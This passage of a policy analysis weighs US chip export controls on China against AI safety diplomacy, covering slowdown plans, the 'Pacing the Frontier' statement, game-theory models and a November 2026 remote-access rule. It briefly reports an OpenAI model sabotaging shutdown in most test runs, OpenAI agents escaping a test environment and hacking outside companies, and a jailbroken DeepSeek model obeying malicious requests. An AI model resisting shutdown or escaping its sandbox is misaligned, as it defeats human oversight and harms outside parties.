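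| B | The United States gains a secure lead and uses it to make AI safer | Lengthen the lead |
| C | The leading company spends its own lead on safety | Help if its closest rival is Chinese |
| D | Companies race, and a few people inside each one work on safety | Little |

*The current bottleneck is political will* reports Greenblatt's tentative guesses that the risk of an AI takeover is about 45% under Plan D, which is roughly the present situation, and 7% under Plan A. If these are about right, shifting one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would cut the total risk by about 0.4 percentage points.

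Another defender of the controls on the forum thought Plans B and C were much more likely than Plan A, and that easing the controls unilaterally would hardly change the chance of an agreement. alesziegler disagreed with both claims and feared that the controls would "poison the well" for later talks. The defender added that a president could try Plan A first and move on to Plan B if it failed, but that people on the forum couldn't choose the order and could only support policies that seemed likely to help across several possible futures.

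The controls clearly help most under Plan B, as alesziegler accepted. Their value under Plan C is more doubtful. A company can slow down only until its nearest competitor catches up, and the nearest competitors of the leading American laboratories are mostly other American laboratories. Holding China back wouldn't give any of them much more time.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* used the same letters for its plans in a long scenario that recommends Plan A. Under that plan, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Zvi explains in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the two countries would jointly control the chip supply and audit data centres. The scenario's Plan B is more aggressive than the forum's because it includes sabotaging rival projects to gain time. The scenario also adds a Plan S, a complete shutdown of AI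 development.

The scenario's supporters have not settled what to do about chip controls in the meantime. Rodriguez and Cox interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, in August 2026, and their list of useful steps includes "enforcing or repealing export controls". Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects this to slow China too, since Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress.

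### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how the controls could be useful leverage and still get in the way of a deal. Suppose China is deciding whether to accept an agreement to slow AI. If both sides keep the agreement, it is worth D to China. If the United States cheats, it is worth L. Racing is worth R, and p is the probability, in China's view, that the United States will keep its word. China accepts if

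p × D + (1 − p) × L > R.

Let D be 10 and L be 0. The other numbers depend on what Washington does with the controls.

| What Washington does | Trust (p) | Value of the deal | Value of racing (R) | China's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the controls | 0.45 | 4.5 | 5 | Refuses |
| Removes them unconditionally | 0.6 | 6 | 7 | Refuses |
| Offers to remove them as part of the deal | 0.6 | 6 | 5 | Accepts |

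With the controls in place, China needs to be more than 50% confident that the United States will keep its word in order to cooperate. Removing the controls unconditionally raises China's confidence from 45% to 60%, but having more chips also makes racing more attractive, so China now needs to be more than 70% confident. If Washington instead removes the controls as part of the deal, China trusts Washington more but still has to race without the chips if it refuses the deal.

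This result depends heavily on the assumption that China would trust a promise to remove the controls as much as their actual removal. If the promise raised China's confidence only to 50%, the deal would be worth the same to China as racing, and China would have no reason to accept. Beijing has grounds to doubt such a promise, since it believes Washington broke the June 2025 understanding within months. Washington could lift the controls in stages as China met its commitments, but each stage would make it easier for China to go back to racing.

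How much removing the controls helps China to race also matters. If removal raised R from 5 to only 5.5, unconditional removal would work as well. An increase that small could be realistic for finished chips if Beijing keeps rationing them, but probably not for chipmaking machines.

L is zero on the assumption that being cheated would be a disaster. With good inspections, China might catch American cheating early and resume racing without having lost much. If L were 2, the deal would be worth 5.6 to China even with the controls in place, and it would accept. Better verification could therefore matter more than anything Washington does with the controls. Under Mallaby's narrower bargain, both countries would keep racing, so each would lose less if the other cheated but also gain less if both kept their word.

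The calculation also leaves out whether the United States would accept. In a later post, alesziegler argued that if controls work, they make an equal agreement harder to reach, because Washington has to give up a larger lead. If racing were worth 7 to the United States and it trusted China 60%, it would refuse the same deal that China accepts in the table. Zvi passes on a similar worry that China might accept equality but not permanent inferiority, while the United States insists on staying ahead. No agreement would then satisfy both, although Zvi notes that many peace treaties looked impossible until governments signed them.

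Nobody knows how likely such a deal is to last. In the comments on Zvi's post, one of the people behind *AI 2040* put the chance that its imagined deal would collapse or seriously weaken before 2040 at about 50%. That estimate comes from someone who wants the deal, so Chinese and American officials would probably be more doubtful.

### The case against AI arms control

Some hawks think Washington shouldn't seek such an agreement at all. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China would sign only to gain an advantage. Courts would make American companies obey the rules, while Communist Party officials would let Chinese companies ignore them. Even if China didn't cheat, they say, a general slowdown would help it because it is behind. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew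 about and did nothing to stop, and the Soviet Union's poor record of keeping arms control agreements.

They also consider an AI agreement almost impossible to verify, because the same model can write a legal document or a fraudulent email, and an inspector would see no difference in the equipment. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, raised a milder version of this problem with Mallaby. He said negotiators know what a nuclear weapon is but would struggle to define an unacceptable use of AI.

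Goldsmith's point is a good argument against rules about how people use AI, but a weaker one against limits on training or on the release of open models, which are easier to define. Dodge and Hochberg's own alternative also needs a lot of inspection. They want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access, and they admit that Washington enforces these restrictions badly today. If Washington can't track chips for a treaty, it will have trouble keeping them from China too.

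The history is also more mixed than they suggest. The Treaty of Versailles failed partly because nobody enforced it, which is a reason to plan for cheating. Mallaby points out that Washington reached agreements with the Soviet Union without trusting its leaders. The United States would need to be able to catch a violation before it became dangerous, and nobody can yet promise that for a secret AI project.

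Their advice to go "as quickly as possible" is harder to defend. They describe a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged an attempt to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 when researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. They see this as a sign that controlling the spread of advanced AI is very important. But keeping such a model from China would not protect Americans from one built in the United States, and faster development would leave less time to fix this behavior.

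Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's leverage over the AI supply chain will halve in five to ten years. If so, the controls will also become less valuable as something to trade. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, agree that the controls only delay China's development of very powerful AI, but they want Washington to use the delay to negotiate. They propose that the two countries keep competing while cooperating on shared dangers, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. They also suggest assuring Beijing that Washington will not use AI to undermine Communist Party rule. The United States would give up less by offering this assurance than by lifting the controls, but Beijing would have no way to verify it.

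## The 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" statement and the case for keeping a lead

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help find ways of slowing AI development. One of them was Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who also wants the government to tighten its chip controls on China. He argues that a country well ahead of its rivals can slow down and be careful without falling behind. If he is right, controls that hold back only China could still make American AI safer.

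### What the signatories asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) consists of two short paragraphs and a one-sentence request. It asks the government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, which means deliberately slowing it at all the leading companies at once. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, or say who should decide when to start. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause"; they want the option of having one later.

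The statement does not mention chips or China. But a slowdown covering every leading company would probably need some of the inspections and chip registers in MIRI's draft treaty, so the signatories have a stake in whether the controls make chips easier or harder to count.

A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day, 28 July, has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employees supplied 533 of the signatures, OpenAI employees 330, Google employees 191 and Meta employees 62. By early August the total had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026). The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and both OpenAI and Anthropic officially backed the statement, according to SmarterX. This is a lot of agreement among fierce competitors, but nearly all the signatures came from four American companies, so they are no evidence of what Chinese developers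 would accept.

The signatories mainly fear that AI will take over AI research. A model that speeds up research helps its developer build a better model sooner, and the better model may speed up research again, a loop researchers call recursive self-improvement. People checking the results for dangers would not get faster at the same rate. The loop has already begun in a limited way, since OpenAI's agents now do some of the company's research tasks unaided. The statement came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into outside companies.

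Anthropic had made a similar appeal in June. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports that two Anthropic executives warned that AI might soon improve itself without human oversight. The company wanted the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, as quoted in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026). This was a weaker request than the immediate pause that SiliconANGLE's headline suggests.

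### Anthropic's case for tighter controls

Amodei supports chip controls more strongly than many safety advocates do. In January 2026, as Washington prepared to license H200 sales, he told an interviewer in Davos that selling the chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

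Amodei gives his reasons in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from the same month. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. AI need not refuse, so it could make repression permanent. It could also help one country dominate the others. Amodei thinks the Chinese government is the most likely to use AI in these ways and that its biggest obstacle is a shortage of chips and chipmaking machines, so he opposes selling it either.

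In the same essay he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if democratic countries stopped, authoritarian ones would carry on, because nobody had a meaningful way to enforce an agreement. Six months later he signed a request for tools to slow AI down. The two positions can be reconciled, because the tools might supply the enforcement he thought was missing. Until they exist, he would rather rely on keeping a lead.

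Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, describes how large that lead might be. Anthropic hopes American models will be 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028. It fears that Chinese models will be only a few months behind and that Beijing will use them for hacking and repression. To get the longer lead, Anthropic wants Washington to stop chip smuggling, cut off Chinese companies' use of restricted chips in foreign data centres, tighten the limits on chipmaking machines and prevent distillation.

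Anthropic cites a study which estimates that, with stronger controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China. If effective computing power grows twelvefold a year, as in the earlier calculations, that would put China just under 12 months behind. This is the bottom of Anthropic's range, so any longer lead would have to come from stopping distillation or from American AI speeding up American research.

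In June, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking machines among themselves and deny them to adversaries. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports the AI OVERWATCH Act as a first step. It also calls for tougher rules at home, under which independent testers would check large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The government could block the release of a model that failed.

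### How a lead could pay for caution

Amodei describes the lead as a "buffer" that democracies can "spend" on building AI more carefully. If American developers were nine months ahead, roughly what a sevenfold advantage in chips implies, they could stop for nine months before China caught up. They could also work at half speed for 18 months, or at three-quarters speed for three years, and use the extra time to test models and secure their data centres. If they wanted to stay six months ahead throughout, they could use up only three of the nine months. The lead might last longer if, as Daniel Kokotajlo expects, slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones too.

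Anthropic adds that a close race discourages caution, because companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also argues that a country with a large lead is better placed to get Chinese cooperation on safety.

All this is reasonable, but tighter controls might not add much time. Under the earlier assumptions, raising the American advantage from 7:1 to 11:1 would add about two months, though this figure is rough because the ratios come from different estimates. Amodei himself doesn't expect the controls to slow China for more than a few years, because China will eventually make its own chips.

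Self-improving AI could shorten or lengthen the lead. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, treats self-improvement as central to the debate over the controls. Suppose automated research makes algorithms in both countries improve thirtyfold a year instead of threefold, while computing power still grows fourfold. An 11-to-one advantage in chips would then give a lead of only six months instead of nearly 12, so the leader would have less time for caution when it needed more.

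If only American developers could automate their research, the effect would be the opposite. After one year, their effective advantage would grow from 11:1 to 110:1. Anthropic expects something like this, because more chips let a company run more experiments and find better algorithms. The value of the lead therefore depends partly on whether American companies can prevent theft of their methods and models, which chip controls don't ensure.

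### Whether the leader slows down

American companies have sometimes used their lead to be careful. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected partners. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. This head start would have been much less useful if a Chinese company had been about to publish a similar model.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July break-in forced the company to pause its model training. The US government also made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks in the summer and made OpenAI delay the full release of another, according to Nolan.

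Like the reviews Mallaby proposed, these examples mostly involve delaying a release. A company can still use an unreleased model for its own research, where self-improvement would happen. The government's power to block a release, which Amodei wants to put into law, would have the same gap unless it also covered use inside the company. OpenAI's pause did affect training, but it followed an emergency.

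Other evidence suggests that companies have become less willing to slow down. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, according to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a similar trend across the industry. This doesn't refute Anthropic's argument, since companies might be more careful with a two-year lead than with a lead of several months. But even in the future Anthropic hopes for, the American lead is still growing in 2028, when it would be shrinking if developers were using it to proceed more cautiously.

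The bigger difficulty, as with Greenblatt's Plan C, is competition among American companies. Suppose the leading company is nine months ahead of China but only two months ahead of another American company. If it stops alone, it loses first place after two months, and the other seven months of its lead over China don't help it.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he said that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* quotes him as saying of Anthropic that "they are locked in a race to get there first". This is one person's account, but it fits the intense competitive pressure that the *Pacing the Frontier* signatories describe.

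Amodei recognises the problem and wants industry standards and regulation to restrain the race among companies in democratic countries, while chip controls hold back everyone else. In the example, a law that slowed every American company equally would let them use all nine months. His argument therefore needs both policies, but Washington has so far adopted only the controls. A safety advocate could reasonably support the controls as preparation for such a law, but without one, the controls mostly lengthen a lead that American companies use up by racing each other.

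### Whether China speeds up

The lead would also shrink if the controls made China work harder on its own chips. Like other defenders of the controls, Anthropic replies that China's push for its own chips began years before the controls did. It also quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the worry that importing American chips would slow that push. The quote is weak evidence because the executive wants to buy the American chips.

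China could also respond by training models faster or testing them less. American progress seems to alarm some people there. After Anthropic announced Mythos, one Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had acquired an automatic Gatling gun. But the analyst was worried about an American model, which would have been just as alarming if China had been free to buy chips.

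The controls probably do more harm by making American offers to slow down hard to believe. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in September, after Coxon's resignation, several AI companies' chief executives called for a slowdown. China called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Chinese officials might have been suspicious anyway, but it can't have helped that a leading advocate of pacing also wants to cut off China's chips.

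Amodei's wider strategy would give them more reason for suspicion. In his January essay, he supports using AI to help democracies' intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". This is almost the opposite of the assurance that Brundage and Werner want Washington to offer Beijing. For restrainers, a lead meant to allow for caution therefore creates much the same security dilemma as one meant to preserve American primacy.

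### A stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma

Boris Babic and Brian Wong, academics at the University of Hong Kong, think it is a mistake to treat AI as a race at all. In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (2026), they criticise Amodei for emphasising safety at home while encouraging an arms race abroad. They compare the rivalry between the United States and China to a stag hunt, a game based on a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau.

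In the story, hunters can catch a stag only if they all work together, but any of them can catch a rabbit alone. A share of the stag is better than a rabbit, so a hunter who expects the others to stay should stay too, but one who expects them to leave should go after a rabbit. For Babic and Wong, the stag represents both the gains from trade in AI and the chance to avoid dangerous mistakes, such as overestimating a threat and escalating in response.

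Babic and Wong contrast this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards a cliff and the one who swerves first loses. A more common comparison is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios applied to the AI companies. In that game, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither cheated than if both did.

The table gives invented payoffs for one country, and the same payoffs apply to the other. The two games differ only in how much a country gains by racing while the other slows down.

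| This country | The other country | Payoff in a stag hunt | Payoff in a prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | Slows down | 4 | 4 |
| Slows down | Races | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Slows down | 3 | 5 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 |

In the stag hunt, a country should slow down if the probability that the other will slow down is more than two-thirds. If p is that probability, slowing down is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). The stag hunt supports the restrainers' case because the main obstacle to an agreement is mistrust, and controls that make China doubt American intentions could cause a race that neither country wants.

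But controls also make racing less rewarding for China. If they took one point off each of its payoffs from racing, China would need to be only one-third confident that the United States would slow down in order to slow down itself. Controls might have the opposite effect on the United States. If a bigger lead raised the value of racing alone from 3 to 5, the United States would be in a prisoner's dilemma and would race even if it were certain that China would slow down.

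In a prisoner's dilemma, trust isn't enough, because each country would gain by cheating a partner that kept its word. An agreement would have to punish cheating. If a country that raced alone lost access to chips, and this lowered its payoff from 5 to 3, the dilemma would become a stag hunt. Chip controls can have this effect only if they depend on what China does. If China can't buy the chips whether it races or slows down, the controls don't penalize racing.

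China would also need a way to punish American cheating, and its control of rare earths is the obvious candidate. Each government would need to learn quickly if the other was racing. The *Pacing the Frontier* signatories want tools that could make this possible, so their request makes sense in either game.

Babic and Wong's argument that AI is a stag hunt is not very convincing. They point out that a developer can exclude people from using a model, as OpenAI did with Chinese users, but that one person's use doesn't prevent another's. They say some economists call this kind of situation a stag hunt. But a game is a stag hunt because of how its payoffs compare, and whether people can share a model doesn't determine those payoffs. Countries can share software and still compete for military advantage, which one gains at the other's expense. Chips are also harder to share than models, since two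 users can't use the full power of the same chip at once.

Which game fits best depends mainly on what each government thinks it would get by winning. Amodei writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. If so, racing while the other country slows down looks very attractive, and the prisoner's dilemma fits better. If people at MIRI are right that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, the winner would get nothing, so neither country would have a reason to race. A government that believed this would slow down without needing much trust in the other. The stag hunt fits views in between, where winning alone is worth something but less than a shared slowdown.

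### Safety groups that reject the race

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised a public attack on Anthropic's position. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also says that the company has quietly weakened its safety promises and lobbied for self-serving regulation, and concludes that it "is not a safe AI company". According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, the statement has more than 1,000 signatories, and Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November.

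The signatories include the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and leaders of MIRI, ControlAI, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, which all campaign on the dangers of advanced AI. Another signatory is Guillaume Verdon, an entrepreneur better known as Beff Jezos, who wants AI development to go faster. People with such different aims can agree that Anthropic's reputation is undeserved without agreeing on what anyone should do instead.

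Many of the safety advocates who signed reject the idea that a careful company should try to reach powerful AI first. Amodei answers that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast. That is probably true if a single company stops alone, but it is a weaker answer to people who want governments to stop all the companies together. Amodei's signature on *Pacing the Frontier* suggests that he no longer rules out a joint stop.

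The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also weakens the assumption that American developers can be trusted with a lead. It gives failing grades to an American company, xAI, as well as to China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral, and calls inadequate safety a global problem. On the other side, Anthropic cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This is a good reason to worry about criminals using Chinese models, but it doesn't show that an American company could control a superintelligent model.

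The November statement takes no position on chip exports, and someone can oppose the race while supporting the controls. The Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm supports the Chip Security Act, which would track exported chips. If the institute's findings are right, keeping chips out of China would still let dangerous developers elsewhere buy all the chips they could. But a group that thinks every frontier developer is unsafe still has a reason to oppose selling more chips to any of them, including Chinese ones.

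MIRI and Anthropic differ mainly over what China would have to do to get the chips. Amodei would eventually welcome into his coalition any country that rejected AI-powered repression, but the Chinese government is unlikely to do so. Under MIRI's draft treaty, China could buy AI chips without changing how it governs, as long as it accepted the same halt and inspections as the United States.

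## New chip curbs and an AI guardrails agreement in one week of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted AI chips in other countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, and reportedly agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. The timing of such a big new control offers some evidence on whether chip controls stop the two countries from cooperating on AI safety. The controls didn't prevent the meeting. It is harder to tell whether they limit what such meetings achieve, because neither leader agreed to anything that would slow AI development.

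### The talks from May to September

Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen was their third of 2026, after Beijing in May and Washington in September. The US was tightening chip controls throughout this period. On 31 May, the Commerce Department issued guidance that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences for advanced chips (Quartz, 2026). By August, Tom's Hardware had reported in *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* that a rule on rented chips was on its way.

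The two governments also planned separate talks on AI for September, led on the American side by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged them to discuss slowing AI development, as employees of the leading AI companies had requested in July. It proposed an emergency line for AI dangers, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on pacing, open publication of research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the two presidents. It argued that the talks required self-interest more than trust. An AI that escaped control and caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and Chinese leaders probably worry more about a reckless American lab than about their own.

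Bessent had already rejected a pause on 8 September, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A hunter in a stag hunt reasons the same way when he expects the others to leave, and the think tank noted hopefully that Chinese cooperation might change his mind. But in November he also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, a belief that gives him a reason to keep going even if China offers to stop.

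His own agenda for the talks was narrower. He wanted guardrails to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Sebastian Mallaby's bargain is similar but includes an offer to lift the chip controls. American officials had also suggested that AI companies in both countries "police themselves" and share information about cyberattacks.

China Central Television, the state broadcaster, set out China's conditions in a post around the start of September. The post was not an official negotiating position, but many observers read it as one. The conditions were that the two sides separate real security threats from technological competition, and that any rules also bind American companies. The broadcaster singled out Anthropic and asked whether Washington shouldn't first investigate its own companies and subject them to outside audits.

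The first condition is a fair complaint about the chip controls, since American officials have justified them by pointing to Chinese weapons and to the need for a large lead. But neither condition required Washington to lift the controls before talking. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already mostly met the second condition. The government has held back Anthropic and OpenAI models while leaving Chinese open-weight models alone, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028.

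Xi then spent three days in Washington. CBS News (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, but it reported no major breakthroughs. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November. The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about machines that surpass people at every task.

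The September agreement set up something close to the think tank's emergency line and gave the two governments a regular meeting, though not one devoted to pacing. The line could be valuable if an American model escaped a test environment and attacked Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies in July. Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack unless someone could quickly explain what had happened. But an emergency line helps governments respond to an accident without making one less likely.

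### How Chinese companies rented restricted chips

A Chinese company that can't legally buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them. For example, a data centre in Malaysia bought the chips, and the Chinese company sent it data and code over the internet and received the results, so the chips never entered China.

This was legal because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security did not count providing computing power through the cloud as an "export". The bureau gave that advice in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Officials almost certainly did not have frontier AI in mind when they wrote it. A company that rents 10,000 chips for three months can train the same model as one that owns them.

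The best-known chip rental company was Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia and rented them to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. $5 billion would buy about 167,000 H100s at $30,000 each. That is 8% of the roughly two million H100-equivalents China had at the end of 2025, or less than two weeks' growth in effective computing power under the earlier assumptions. The effect was probably larger, because other companies also rented out chips and Megaspeed's customers included some of China's strongest AI developers.

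American officials also suspect Megaspeed of sending chips into China itself, which would be smuggling. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Justice Department later took over the criminal inquiry. In November 2026, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks later.

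Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) adds that he said Nvidia had complied with the export rules, and that a Justice Department official had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. His testimony supports tighter checks on where chips go but has little bearing on renting, which needed no smuggling.

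### What now needs a licence

The bureau normally drafts chip rules and asks other departments for comments, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the new rule. Chris McGuire, Mallaby's opponent in the debate over the controls, took this as proof that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule "to the bitter end". Bessent had publicly accused the department of being slow to act on Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed because he feared a "blow up" with China.

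The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), sets two main requirements. One is that an exporter must get a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to a "significant" amount of computing power. This applies to data centres in any foreign country and to companies whose ultimate parent is Chinese, wherever they operate. It also covers companies from the other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

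Under the other requirement, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau considers diversion especially likely. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file the required reports, which *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. Microsoft could therefore stock a data centre in Malaysia without a licence under this requirement, but a Malaysian company could not.

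"Significant" means a total of more than 12 million points on the bureau's speed score across all the chips in use, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, that many chips could do about 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. They could have trained DeepSeek's V3 in about four months but would have needed two years for GPT-4. Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia may hold more than a hundred times as many. The limit leaves room for small developers and makes it much harder to rent enough chips in one place for a frontier model.

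A developer could try to stay below the limit by renting 700 chips at each of ten data centres. The bureau anticipated this, so it adds up the chips across "linked" data centres, which share work over a network. Ten unlinked data centres would still escape the limit. They would be nearly as good as a single large one for answering customers' questions but much worse for training one large model, although advances in distributed training are narrowing that difference.

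The bureau exempted rentals for the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use to choose what people see, saying these systems pose less of a threat. It will decide other applications case by case, with no presumption of refusal. The requirements apply to chips that move to or within a foreign country, so they don't seem to cover chips in American data centres, where McGuire had said DeepSeek could legally train its next model.

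Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have chips made abroad, in response to cases like that of a shell company that obtained two million chips from TSMC for Huawei. The bureau threatens to punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting their exports to the United States.

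The bureau aims to hold back Chinese AI. It writes that the restrictions will undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models, and it lists weapons, cyberattacks, theft of algorithms and disinformation as the dangers. These reasons are much the same as in 2022, and none of them is a reason for the United States to slow its own developers.

The rule's one clear benefit for verification is that data centres must find out who their customers are and who owns those customers, which a location check on a chip can't reveal. But the data centres will report this information to Washington, and it will show nothing about what American companies are doing.

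The rule could also make Chinese AI harder to monitor. When a Chinese laboratory rents chips in Malaysia, foreign inspectors might be able to visit the building, and the owner can cut the laboratory off. Outsiders lose both advantages if the laboratory uses Huawei chips in China instead. A safety advocate might have preferred to let the rentals continue if customers reported their large training runs. The bureau decides licences case by case, so it could still require such reports, though its stated aims suggest it has other priorities.

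### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This is a weak source for such an important claim, and it does not describe the guardrails. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into what the word meant.

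Bessent was more specific the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The Chinese account is vaguer. Xi said the two countries should communicate more, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times, according to *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), a report for the state news agency Xinhua (杨 and 王, 2026). The report mentions neither guardrails nor a military pledge. It does say the two countries agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between them, which might eventually cover AI.

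Because the accounts differ, Beijing has not publicly committed itself to Bessent's wording. That doesn't mean he made the pledge up, since governments often publicise different parts of a meeting. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the pledge would work. Nobody has defined a "major" action, for instance, or said whether a human who approves a list of targets in ten seconds counts as involved. Outsiders would also struggle to check compliance, because a weapon that waits for human approval can look the same as one that doesn't.

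The pledge could still reduce the danger of a war that starts by mistake, which matters a lot to restrainers. Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower pledge in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a country could keep either promise while training the most powerful model it can. Nothing reported from Shenzhen limits the size of a training run, the release of a model or the number of chips a company may use, or provides for inspections. The agreement therefore gives little protection to people who fear losing control of AI, though it does give them a reason to support further talks.

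The United States does not seem to have offered any chips in return. Bessent said afterwards that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that the new rule had "curtailed" remote access. He also noted a "paucity" of Chinese H200 orders, though Nvidia had by then stopped shipping the chip to China.

### Beijing's response to the rule

Chinese officials attacked the rule the day after it appeared. A foreign ministry spokesperson called it "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two sides' understandings, as reported in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Ministry of Commerce threatened countermeasures should the United States "insist on going its own way", but also asked to settle the matter through consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced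 semiconductors* (2026).

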